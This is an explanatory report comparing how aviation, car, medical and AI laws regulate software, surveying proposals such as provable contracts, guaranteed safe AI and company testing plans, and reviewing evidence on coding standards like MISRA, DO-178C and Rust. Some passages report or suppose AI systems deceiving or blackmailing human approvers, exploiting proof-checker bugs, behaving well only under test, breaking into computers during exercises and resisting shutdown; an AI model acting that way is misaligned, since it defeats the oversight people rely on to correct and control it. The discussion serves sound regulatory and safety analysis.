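In some industries, the law already covers how software is developed, whether or not the software includes AI. Before an airliner can fly passengers, its manufacturer must convince the aviation authority that its systems are safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the EU's aviation agency, EASA, both accept compliance with DO-178C, the industry's software standard, as one way of showing that software is safe. The manufacturer may propose another method but must persuade the authority that it is adequate.

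ED-324, the planned standard for machine learning, is still unfinished, and aviation regulators have begun to address the subject themselves. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed after approval, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in service. Inspectors can at least examine a definite version of a learned system. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, covering uses in which AI assists people or works alongside them.

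Car regulation varies by country. In the EU, authorities must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold, and UN regulations require the manufacturer to show that it manages cybersecurity and software updates properly. For automated lane-keeping, the manufacturer must also show how it analysed and tested the system's safety. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal safety standards don't prescribe a process for developing software. ISO 26262, the industry's standard for electronic safety, is voluntary there. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI in road vehicles, was published in December 2024, but it ranks below a full standard.

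The EU's Medical Device Regulation sets the clearest legal duty on how software is developed. Its first annex requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a quality system that covers design checks and software validation. The FDA can also approve a plan that describes what the manufacturer will change in an AI device and how it will test each new version. The manufacturer can then retrain the model within those limits without applying again. This partly solves the problem that evidence about old weights may not hold for new ones.

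General standards for safety equipment are further behind. IEC 61508, the basic standard for safety-related electronics, recommends against using AI to correct faults at its three highest assurance levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on how AI might be used in safety functions, describes methods but sets no requirements, so a developer cannot be certified against it. A fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow.

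### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is bound | What it requires of code | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Mainly suppliers | Procedures for design, verification and testing | Mostly the supplier, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Suppliers of models | Nothing specific; the voluntary code of practice includes security review of software that can reach unreleased weights | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
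| Cyber Resilience Act (in full from December 2027) | Mainly manufacturers of digital products | Secure design, security tests, no known exploitable vulnerabilities | Mostly the manufacturer, with outside assessors for some products | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| Product Liability Directive | Mainly manufacturers and importers | Nothing directly | Courts, after harm | Compensation |
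| NIST framework and AI profile | Nobody, unless a contract includes them | Secure coding, examination of code, testing | The customer | Whatever the contract provides |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Nothing beyond what the company's own framework promises | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Nothing specific | State officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
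| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers may volunteer | Nothing | Federal agencies test the model's hacking abilities | None |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Internal standards for controls, due January 31, 2027 | Internal teams, hired auditors and board committees | None |
| Aviation rules | Manufacturers | DO-178C or an accepted alternative | FAA or EASA | No certificate |
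| Car rules | Manufacturers | In the EU, evidence of managed security, updates and safety; in the US, no set process | EU approval authorities; US makers certify themselves | No EU approval; US recalls and fines |
| Medical device rules | Manufacturers | Controlled development, verification and validation | FDA, or approved assessors in the EU | No market access, or recall |

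## Who has proposed stricter rules, and what would they require?

Researchers, campaigners and AI companies have proposed rules stricter than current law, but they disagree about what to regulate. A few researchers want mathematical proof that an AI system, or the code that confines it, meets a specification. The leading AI companies want tests of the finished model, which would leave them free to write their code as they like.

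### Boards, treaties and bridges

The earliest proposals would have controlled research projects rather than code. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed safety proposals for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of thinking. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had suggested review boards like those that approve medical experiments at universities. If a board found that a project was related to AGI, it could supervise the work, limit its funding or ban it. The judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival.

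Grant Wilson's plan was the most detailed. Under a new treaty, a body of experts would decide whether AGI or some other research raised a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. The treaty would also set up oversight of scientific publications.

The legal scholar John McGinnis thought that governments should leave AGI development unregulated and pay for research into safe AGI instead. Funding and regulation are partly compatible, since funded research could produce the methods that a later law requires. But funding alone doesn't give a company a reason to adopt a safe design that costs more than an unsafe one. Review boards have a different weakness. They judge a project by its plan, so a board could have approved OpenAI's 2019 experiment with cheerful text and never learned that someone later flipped the sign of the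 reward.

GoodAI, a Czech AI company, came closer to proposing regulation of code in a blog post based on a workshop. It complained that programmers often treat bugs as normal and plan to fix them later, whereas nobody would commission a bridge from engineers who worked that way. It wanted AI developers to meet high standards like those for medical and aeroplane software. This could be done through binding rules, like the stricter American pollution limits of 1975 that led carmakers to fit catalytic converters to almost every new car, or through a certificate that companies could advertise, like the label on free-range eggs. GoodAI admitted that an algorithm is harder to inspect than a catalytic converter, and it didn't name a standard. That leaves a large gap, because aviation's software standards don't yet cover a model's weights.

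### How proof-carrying code works

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed a much stricter scheme, in which computers would enforce the rules. It covers both code that AI writes and code that confines AI. People write and approve a specification, with AI helping them find gaps in it. An AI that nobody has to trust then writes a program and a formal proof that the program meets the specification. The hardware runs the program only if a small proof checker accepts the proof.

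The computer scientist George Necula developed the central idea, proof-carrying code, in the late 1990s. In his design, the receiving machine works out for itself what the author has to prove. Suppose the specification forbids a search program from looking outside its list, and the program contains the repaired midpoint line, low + (high − low) / 2. From that line, the machine generates the statement that, for all 32-bit integers with 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the result lies between low and high. The attached proof has to establish exactly that statement. It might show that high − low is neither negative nor larger than high, so it cannot overflow; that half of it, rounded down, lies between 0 and high − low; and that adding low therefore gives a number between low and high. The checker confirms each step.

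If a hostile author puts back the faulty line, (low + high) / 2, and keeps the old proof, the machine generates a new statement from the changed line. Neither the old proof nor any other can establish that statement, because it is false for large 32-bit integers. The checker tests every step of a proof, so a valid proof can be accepted even if a criminal or a deceptive AI wrote it.

The scheme also relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. If each step offered ten choices, a 100-step proof would be one of 10^100 candidates, but the checker would only have to read 100 steps. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. People can inspect 300 lines thoroughly, and they would need to, because the checker is part of the trusted base. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superhuman AI cannot prove something false. This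 holds for sound logic, but an AI that found a bug in the checker could get a false proof accepted.

The specification could also be too weak. According to the paper, it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The paper also mentions that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch system could be proven to reject every wrong code and still launch missiles for anyone who guessed eight zeros.

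Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them. They describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. Under their scheme, the chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each operate only if given a proof of safety. Proving that a new stretch of DNA is harmless would be much harder than proving that a drone will stay out of a city, because it needs a formal account of much of biology rather than a map and a model of flight.

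The authors compare their scheme to drug regulation, in which a company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. But they don't expect most of today's AI products to pass. They think that neural networks are generally too messy to verify, and that AI should instead discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. Under their rule, software written this way would replace current chatbots.

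### Provable contracts instead of lawsuits

Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, accepts that the threat of lawsuits works to some extent for current AI but thinks it will fail for AGI. An AI that can break into computers could erase the records a court would need. Victims might also be unable to find anyone to sue, because people can download open models, alter them and run them anonymously. Meta's open models alone have had more than a billion downloads.

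Omohundro would put a "provable contract" between the AI and whatever it acts on. The contract is a set of rules that people choose in advance and write in a formal language. The AI must submit each proposed action with a proof that it obeys the rules, and a secure computer carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Omohundro prefers this to having a person approve each action, because people are slow and an AI could deceive, bribe or blackmail them.

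In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, a contract could have allowed connections only to a list of practice machines. That would probably have stopped all four break-ins, but an ordinary firewall can check an address against a list without a proof from the AI. Proofs become useful when the gate can't easily test the rule directly, such as when an AI submits a long program that must never leak a password.

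Broader rules would take enormous effort to write. Omohundro suggests that AI could translate existing manuals of physics, engineering and economics into formal language, and notes that formal versions are usually four to ten times as long as the originals. Someone would still have to validate that the two versions meant the same thing. The contracts also wouldn't fully replace liability, because if the rules failed to forbid a harmful action, its victims would still need someone to compensate them.

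### Guaranteed safe AI

A rule such as "do not cause anyone's death" concerns the world outside the computer, so a proof that an AI system follows it has to include assumptions about how that world works. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for this problem. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

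The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows how far the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For a self-driving car, the world model might cover brakes, wet roads and pedestrians, and the specification might cap the chance of hitting someone on each trip. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, so the model could allow any movement up to running speed, and the verifier would have to show that the car meets the specification for every such movement. The result could be a formal proof or a weaker guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

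The paper grades the first two parts, the world model and the specification, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models run from level 0, which means having no model, to level 5, where no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. The levels in between include learned simulators that nobody can interpret (level 1), models that human experts have fully audited (level 3) and models that someone has formally verified against the laws of physics (level 4). Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in all circumstances. Developers already write specifications for limited properties, such as a robot avoiding collisions. But the paper acknowledges that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would be hard to formalise, because the harm depends on countless facts about the world and "harm"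 itself is vague.

A proof within this framework is only as reliable as the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)^n that the system will be safe. Over a thousand steps, an error rate of one in a thousand gives a lower bound of about 37%, while an error rate of one in a million gives 99.9%.

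One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. The authors reply that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complex plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The reply seems only partly convincing, because the AI's model could be buried in weights that nobody can read, while a regulator needs one that people can audit. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests a way to narrow this gap. Its proposed agents would learn a model from experience while building a symbolic version that verification tools can analyse.

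### Who has to prove what

All these schemes put the burden of proof on the developer. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, defended this principle by comparing AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, which must all meet safety criteria before sale. If an AI company cannot show that its system meets the criteria, he said, "so be it". *Affirmative safety* (2024) makes the same comparison with high-risk industries.

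But Russell also told the senators that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude exactly the systems that threaten human existence. There was also no accepted safe design that a law could require, as there is for nuclear reactors. So he proposed some minimum rules in the meantime and an agency to license companies and register their systems. Companies would have to withdraw any system that copied itself or broke into other computers, and every system would need a demonstrably effective way to shut down all its copies. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly have broken the rule on break-ins, although withdrawal from the market has little effect on a model that is still in testing.

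In the longer term, he wanted computers to run only software known to be safe, instead of running anything not known to be malicious. At first, the hardware could check for a digital signature from an authorised software company. He thought proof-carrying code would be better because it needs no licensing authority to decide whom to trust. The plan might be enforceable because only a few companies make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

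His demands have since become more specific. He wants the annual probability of an AI catastrophe to be below one in 100 million, according to Shortform's summary of a December 2025 interview. He also wants licences and minimum safety standards to apply both before companies build frontier systems and before they release them, according to AInauten's summary of his 2026 Guardian article.

*Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Tegmark co-founded, is the clearest attempt to turn the demand for proof into law. The requirements depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy (long tasks without much supervision), generality (a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (expert performance at what it does best). A system strong in one of these needs a safety audit, while a system strong in two needs a numerical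 limit on the risk of major harm, which national authorities must approve. The institute compares this to American nuclear power plants, whose operators must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million, a hundred times the risk that Russell's limit for AI allows.

The standards would require formal proof only for systems that are strong in all three. Before deploying such a system, the company would have to submit formal verification of its cybersecurity, its controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and its robustness to malicious use. National authorities would have to certify it. The proof of controllability would have to include a proof that the system will never resist being turned off. Training such a system would require approval of a safety and security plan, but no proof. Systems above certain limits on computing power, such as 10^27 operations in training, would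 be prohibited until an international agreement lifted the cap.

Some of the required properties would be easier to prove than others. Engineers could probably prove that a switch cuts the power whatever the model outputs, since that concerns ordinary hardware and software. Proving that the model will never talk an operator out of using the switch would be far harder. The standards also don't define "robustness to malicious use" precisely enough for a proof.

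Today's best agents probably meet all three definitions, because they carry out long tasks alone, in many fields, at an expert level. Under these standards, companies would have to withdraw them until somebody proved them controllable, which would amount to a ban for as long as nobody could. The Future of Life Institute expects AI to solve this by writing verifiable programs to replace the networks that nobody can verify, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

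### Rules for programmers

Some proposals would regulate the people who write software. In *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, a post from September 2026, Pete Warden, an engineer who has worked at Apple, argues that programmers should be accountable in a similar way to structural engineers, who stamp the plans they approve and are personally responsible if the building falls down. California began to license civil engineers after the St Francis Dam collapsed in 1928 and killed around 400 people. Warden doesn't want compulsory licences for programmers, however. The United States has about two million software engineers, many of them self-taught, and only a tenth as many civil engineers. Software also crosses borders and keeps changing after release, so an inspector cannot approve one final set of plans.

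Warden proposes a voluntary accreditation that employers could come to expect for senior jobs. Every project would have one named owner with the power to veto unsafe decisions. An executive could still fire the owner, but the owner's written objection, citing a recognised code of ethics, would help anyone who later sued the company. He also wants an anonymous system for reporting software incidents, modelled on NASA's for aviation, and suggests that large customers such as governments should demand quality standards from their suppliers.

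Accreditation would help prevent some of the failures at AI companies more than others. If a named person had been responsible for the network settings in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, they might well have checked that the models were offline. But Anthropic's engineers had good reason to trust the compiler that corrupted Claude's choice of words, and a professional qualification wouldn't have helped them find the bug.

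The dispute over compulsory licences is much older. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and supporters argued that the public deserved the same protection from bad software as from bad bridges. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, opposed licensing soon afterwards. It considered licences premature and doubted that they would make software more reliable, since the field had no settled body of knowledge to examine people on. A national licensing exam began in 2013 and ended in 2019, after fewer than a hundred people had taken it. Warden now suggests that the ACM could host his voluntary scheme.

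### Testing the finished model

In the summer of 2026, three leading AI companies or their heads published plans for federal oversight. The plans focus on what a model can do and how it behaves, and none sets a standard for writing code.

Coin Insider reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and said that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails high safety standards. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) details the rules, which would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes any of these worse. An independent evaluator would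 review the results, with access to the company's unredacted reports and most capable models.

Anthropic suggests that a government agency could fine an AI company, stop it from deploying more models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, the law could require the agency to go to court first, or let it act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. The agency would then depend heavily on the evaluator's judgment.

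Aviation authorities examine how a manufacturer developed its software as well as how the aircraft performs. Anthropic's plan borrows mainly the tests from aviation, along with the power to stop a model from being used. Its closest equivalent to a rule about code is a required security programme for the whole development environment, including regular attempts by testers to break in. That programme is meant to stop thieves and disloyal insiders, and it might miss an honest mistake in reward code.

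Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposes a new standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain, is an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under a federal agency's supervision. AI companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he had briefed the Trump administration and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

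*Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) notes that Mark Thomas had earlier made a similar proposal in the online publication Lawfare. Thomas argued that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes most leading AI companies, could serve as the standards body if it had legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

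OpenAI's plan has the weakest controls on releasing models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make companies submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre. Khan (2026), in a markup of the plan, notes that the centre could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's staff and equipment. Companies would also hire outside auditors every year and remain liable for severe harm, although the plan doesn't say how that liability would work. Khan adds that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, one of the main dangers the tests are supposed to cover.

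There are still good reasons to regulate the finished model. Tests can catch behaviour that a review of the code would probably miss, such as the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra. Testers also don't need a complete specification of good behaviour to check whether a model helps to make a weapon. Tests are easier to update than a programming standard, and Hassabis suggests updating them every three months. OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead the testing because no state can match its expertise, resources and access. Testing the finished model also suits the companies, because they would keep control of how they write their software.

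But tests have serious limits. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months, and users still got around its safeguards within a day of release. A model might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. A test before release comes too late to prevent harm during development, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's plan would partly address this by requiring companies to report on especially risky models they use internally.

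Rules for code and tests of models work better together, because a coding mistake can undermine the tests. Hassabis wants assessors to check that models write out their reasoning in a form people can read. A defect like the one that exposed Claude's reasoning to the reward code could make that reasoning less revealing. Requiring companies to check for this defect would make the later test more trustworthy.

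### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it regulates | Who checks | What follows a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy and Fox | AGI research projects | Review boards | Supervision, less funding or a ban |
| Wilson's treaty | Research that experts consider dangerous | An international expert body, then states | Regulation or a temporary ban |
| GoodAI | AI algorithms and their development | Regulators or certifiers | No sale, or no certificate |
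| Tegmark and Omohundro | Programs, including those AI writes | A proof checker | The hardware refuses to run the program |
| Omohundro's provable contracts | Each action an AI takes | A proof checker | The action doesn't happen |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | An AI system's effects on the world | A verifier, using a world model | No safety guarantee |
| Russell | AI systems, and eventually all software | An agency, and eventually the hardware | No sale, withdrawal or refusal to run |
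| Future of Life Institute, strictest tier with a route to approval | Systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence | National authorities, using the company's formal proof | No deployment |
| Warden | Programmers and their projects | A professional body and a named project owner | No direct penalty, but a stronger case for anyone who sues |
| Anthropic | Mainly finished models | Independent evaluators, then an agency | Fines, a block on deployment or limits on use |
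| Hassabis | Finished models | An industry-funded standards body | Nothing binding at first; later, no US deployment |
| OpenAI | Mainly finished models | CAISI and yearly auditors | The company can still release the model but may be liable for harm |

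## Do coding standards and assurance levels reduce defects?

Some coding rules reduce defects. The best evidence is for a narrow rule about which language to use. Google had far fewer memory errors in its Android phone software after it began writing new code in a language that prevents most of them. The evidence for whole standards is weaker, partly because the firms that follow them differ from other firms in many ways. Most of the evidence comes from code people wrote for aircraft, televisions and phones. Measured defect rates for AI-written code vary widely and are often close to those for human code.

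### How DO-178C and IEC 61508 work

DO-178C, the software standard for airliners, sets stricter requirements for software whose failure could do more harm. Safety engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft went wrong, and the worst outcome determines the assurance level of the software behind it. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, such as showing that tests cover every requirement. Some objectives require independence, which means someone other than the author must do the checking.

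| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
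| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The developer must also be able to trace each high-level requirement down through more detailed ones to the source code, and trace the code back up, according to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. This reveals requirements that haven't been implemented and code that is suspect because no requirement calls for it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends this traceability as a model for AI developers because it lets aviation authorities audit what a manufacturer did, but the paper doesn't measure its effect on defects.

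IEC 61508, the basic standard for safety electronics, sets target failure rates for four safety levels. For equipment that runs continuously, the lowest level allows between 10^-6 and 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The top level allows between 10^-9 and 10^-8, or one dangerous failure in roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years of operation. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the top level allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands.

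These targets apply to a complete safety function, including its sensors and valves. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of similar valves. Software doesn't wear out, and each new program has its own defects, so engineers can't estimate its failure rate the same way. IEC 61508 instead recommends techniques for writing and checking software, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. The standard itself can't show whether these techniques achieve the target rate.

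### Four tests for one decision

The main extra testing requirement at Level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a program allows reverse thrust, which slows an airliner after landing, if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, or if a mechanic has switched on a test mode. MC/DC requires tests that show each of these three conditions changing the result on its own. The conditions can be combined in eight ways, but four tests are enough.

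| Test | A: on the ground | B: lever pulled | C: test mode | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten separate conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

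Level B requires only that the whole decision comes out true in at least one test and false in at least one other. A tester could achieve that with test 1 and a test in which all three conditions are false. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the faulty line would pass both tests. Test 2 exposes the mistake, because the faulty line would allow reverse thrust in mid-air.

MC/DC can still miss a condition that the programmer left out, because testers measure it on the code as written. If the programmer forgot the lever and wrote "A or C", the line has only two conditions, and a tester could cover both with the lever pulled every time. Somebody would have to find the omission by tracing the requirement to the code. MC/DC would miss the faulty midpoint line in binary search too, since that line contains no decision and tests on a short list can cover the entire program. DO-178C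 also calls for checks of arithmetic and tests with abnormal values, which might catch the overflow.

### What aviation's record can show

Software has controlled the flight surfaces of airliners since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988. Although thousands of aircraft now run millions of lines of code, investigators seem never to have blamed a fatal airliner crash mainly on code that departed from its requirements.

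Certified software can contain defects. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply and climbed on its own after leaving Perth, because its software had started using data from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and landed safely. Investigators traced the climb to a software error that certification had missed.

We can't tell from the safety record of airliners how much DO-178C, the standard for their software, contributes. Airliners also have trained crews, backup computers, compulsory incident reports and regulators who can order a repair to every aircraft of a type, all of which stop defects from killing people. Accident rates were already falling steeply in the 1960s and 1970s, before the first version of the standard appeared in the early 1980s. Almost every airliner now flies with software written to the standard,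 so there is nothing to compare it with.

Comparisons between industries can also mislead because careful firms are more likely to adopt a standard, and they would probably write better code than other firms even without one. Engineers also tend to keep critical programs small, and a small program has fewer defects in total even if its defects per line are average. A standard may encourage this by making critical code expensive, which is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the required checks find defects.

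Catastrophic failures are also too rare to count. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year with software that fails catastrophically once in a billion hours. The fleet would average one such failure every 333 years. If the software were ten times worse, there would still be about a 74% chance of a decade without one. Researchers therefore usually count defects instead.

### Defects left in certified aircraft software

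The C-130J Hercules, a Lockheed Martin military transport aircraft, provides a more direct test. Britain's Ministry of Defence wanted extensive static analysis of the software it was buying, and AeroSystems International analysed all of the aircraft's software after certification. *SPARK*, a sales brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, reports that the analysts found significant safety-critical errors in code that had passed at Level A, and no statistically significant difference in remaining errors between Level A and Level B code.

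Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ published broader results in CrossTalk, an American defence software journal, in 2003. He pooled figures from several aircraft software programs, ranging from anti-skid brakes to flight control and from 3,000 to 300,000 lines. He also found no significant difference between Levels A and B, and surprising amounts of the code at both levels could never run. He concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies that static analysis can find.

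This casts some doubt on the value of MC/DC, which Level A requires and Level B doesn't. If the extra tests had removed many defects, the analysts should have found more in the Level B code, unless the tests catch a kind of defect that static analysis misses. But the two levels share nearly all their objectives, so comparing them is weak evidence on whether the standard as a whole beats having none. Neither source gives the sample sizes, so the analysts could have missed a modest difference.

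The programming language seemed to matter much more. On average, German's analysts found one anomaly per 6 to 38 lines of C, one per 40 lines of Ada and one per 250 lines of SPARK, a restricted version of Ada that tools can analyse thoroughly. Only about 1% of all anomalies had safety implications. At those rates, 200,000 lines of SPARK would contain around 800 anomalies, of which perhaps eight would have safety implications.

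Praxis Critical Systems, which sold SPARK tools, claimed a larger effect: ten times fewer errors in Ada than in C, and another ten times fewer in SPARK. German's averages give a ratio of about six between Ada and SPARK, and between one and seven for C and Ada. Even these ratios probably overstate what the languages achieve by themselves. Different teams used them for different systems, and programmers who write SPARK normally run its analysis tool as they go, so they have already removed many of the anomalies that a later analysis would look for. For a regulator this hardly matters if the rule requires both the language and the tool. (The evidence on full proofs, which SPARK also supports, is a separate matter.)

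### Do MISRA's rules point to real faults?

MISRA C is a set of rules for writing safer programs in C. A group of British car companies first published it in 1998, and many other industries have since adopted it. The rules ban constructs that experts consider risky, such as "goto" statements, which jump to another part of the program. Tools can check most of the rules automatically, and ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, highly recommends this kind of checking, called static analysis, at all four of its levels. But the certification company exida describes a first attempt to check a program this way as producing thousands of warnings.

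If the rules work as intended, lines that break them should be faulty more often than other lines. Boogerd and Moonen tested this in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), using about 91,000 lines of C written for a small card that lets a phone receive television. The programmers at NXP, a chip company, weren't following a coding standard, so the code contained many violations. The researchers tracked each violation through 214 versions of the software and recorded whether anyone later changed that line to fix a fault.

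About 17% of all lines were part of such a repair, so a tool that flagged lines at random would be right 17% of the time. Of the 72 rules that the programmers had broken, only nine did significantly better than this, and 29 never flagged a faulty line. Even among the rules whose violations rose and fell with the number of known faults, only 7% of violations were on lines that somebody later repaired. A line that broke a typical MISRA rule was, if anything, less likely than average to be faulty.

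Fixing harmless violations can also do damage, because any edit might introduce a new fault. Boogerd and Moonen cite an earlier study in which 15% of corrections introduced one. At that rate, fixing 100 violations of a rule when only 7% of them point to real faults would remove at most seven faults and add 15. Full compliance might therefore have made the software less reliable. However, the 15% figure comes from repairs to other software, and replacing a banned construct is often easier than repairing a fault.

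*Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009) describes how the researchers repeated the test on a larger and more mature NXP television component. In this project, 10 of 88 rules performed better than chance, but only one of the ten had done so in the first project. About 30% of all lines broke a rule, and a single rule accounted for 83% of the violations. Three of the ten useful rules concerned conversions between number types, which an architect on the project had already suspected of causing faults.

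These results count against a law requiring every MISRA rule, but they don't show that MISRA is useless. Both projects came from one company. The method misses faults that programmers fixed by adding new lines, such as a forgotten check. It also measures the value of cleaning up old code, which requires risky edits that programmers can avoid by following the rules from the start. Boogerd and Moonen recommend starting a project with a few rules that suit it and adding others as they prove useful. A regulator could allow this under a goal-based regulation but would struggle to do so under a fixed list of rules.

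### Android's move to Rust

Google has much stronger evidence for the simpler rule of using a language that prevents most memory errors. It introduced one such language, Rust, as an alternative to C and C++ in Android, and by 2025 its own programmers were adding slightly more Rust than C++. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

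Google estimates that its Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single vulnerability in roughly five million lines, and engineers caught it before release. One case is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even if there were five, the rate would be one per million lines, still about a thousand times lower than in C and C++.

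The age of the code is a bigger concern. The C and C++ figure is historical and includes code that attackers and testers have searched for years, while most of the Rust is new. Google was also adding other protections during this period, so the fall since 2019 can't be attributed entirely to Rust. But these differences alone are very unlikely to explain an advantage this large.

Rust also seems to help prevent mistakes other than memory errors. Vander Stoep reports that Google's programmers undid medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar-sized changes in C++, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Many of these programmers write both languages, so differences in skill are less likely to explain the gap, though programmers may choose Rust for different kinds of work.

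The contrast with MISRA probably comes from how the rules work. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause a memory error, except in marked "unsafe" sections, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Many MISRA rules ban code patterns that only sometimes accompany a mistake. But preventing memory errors leaves other kinds of defects in place, and more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were unrelated to memory safety.

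### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. In both crashes the sensor's reading was wrong. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors, and it could activate again each time the pilots corrected it.

The software met its requirements, and a formal proof of this would have succeeded. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within seconds, and had judged that its effects in normal flight would be less than catastrophic. Even perfect code, traced to every requirement and tested with full MC/DC, would have pushed the nose down in the same way.

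Defenders of aviation's rules reply that DO-178C was never supposed to catch this. It takes the software requirements from a wider certification process, in which engineers assess the hazards of the whole aircraft and check their assumptions about the crew. That process should have rejected a system that could crash an airliner because of one bad sensor. They are right about DO-178C, but the wider process still failed. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important people at the FAA didn't know how powerful it had become.

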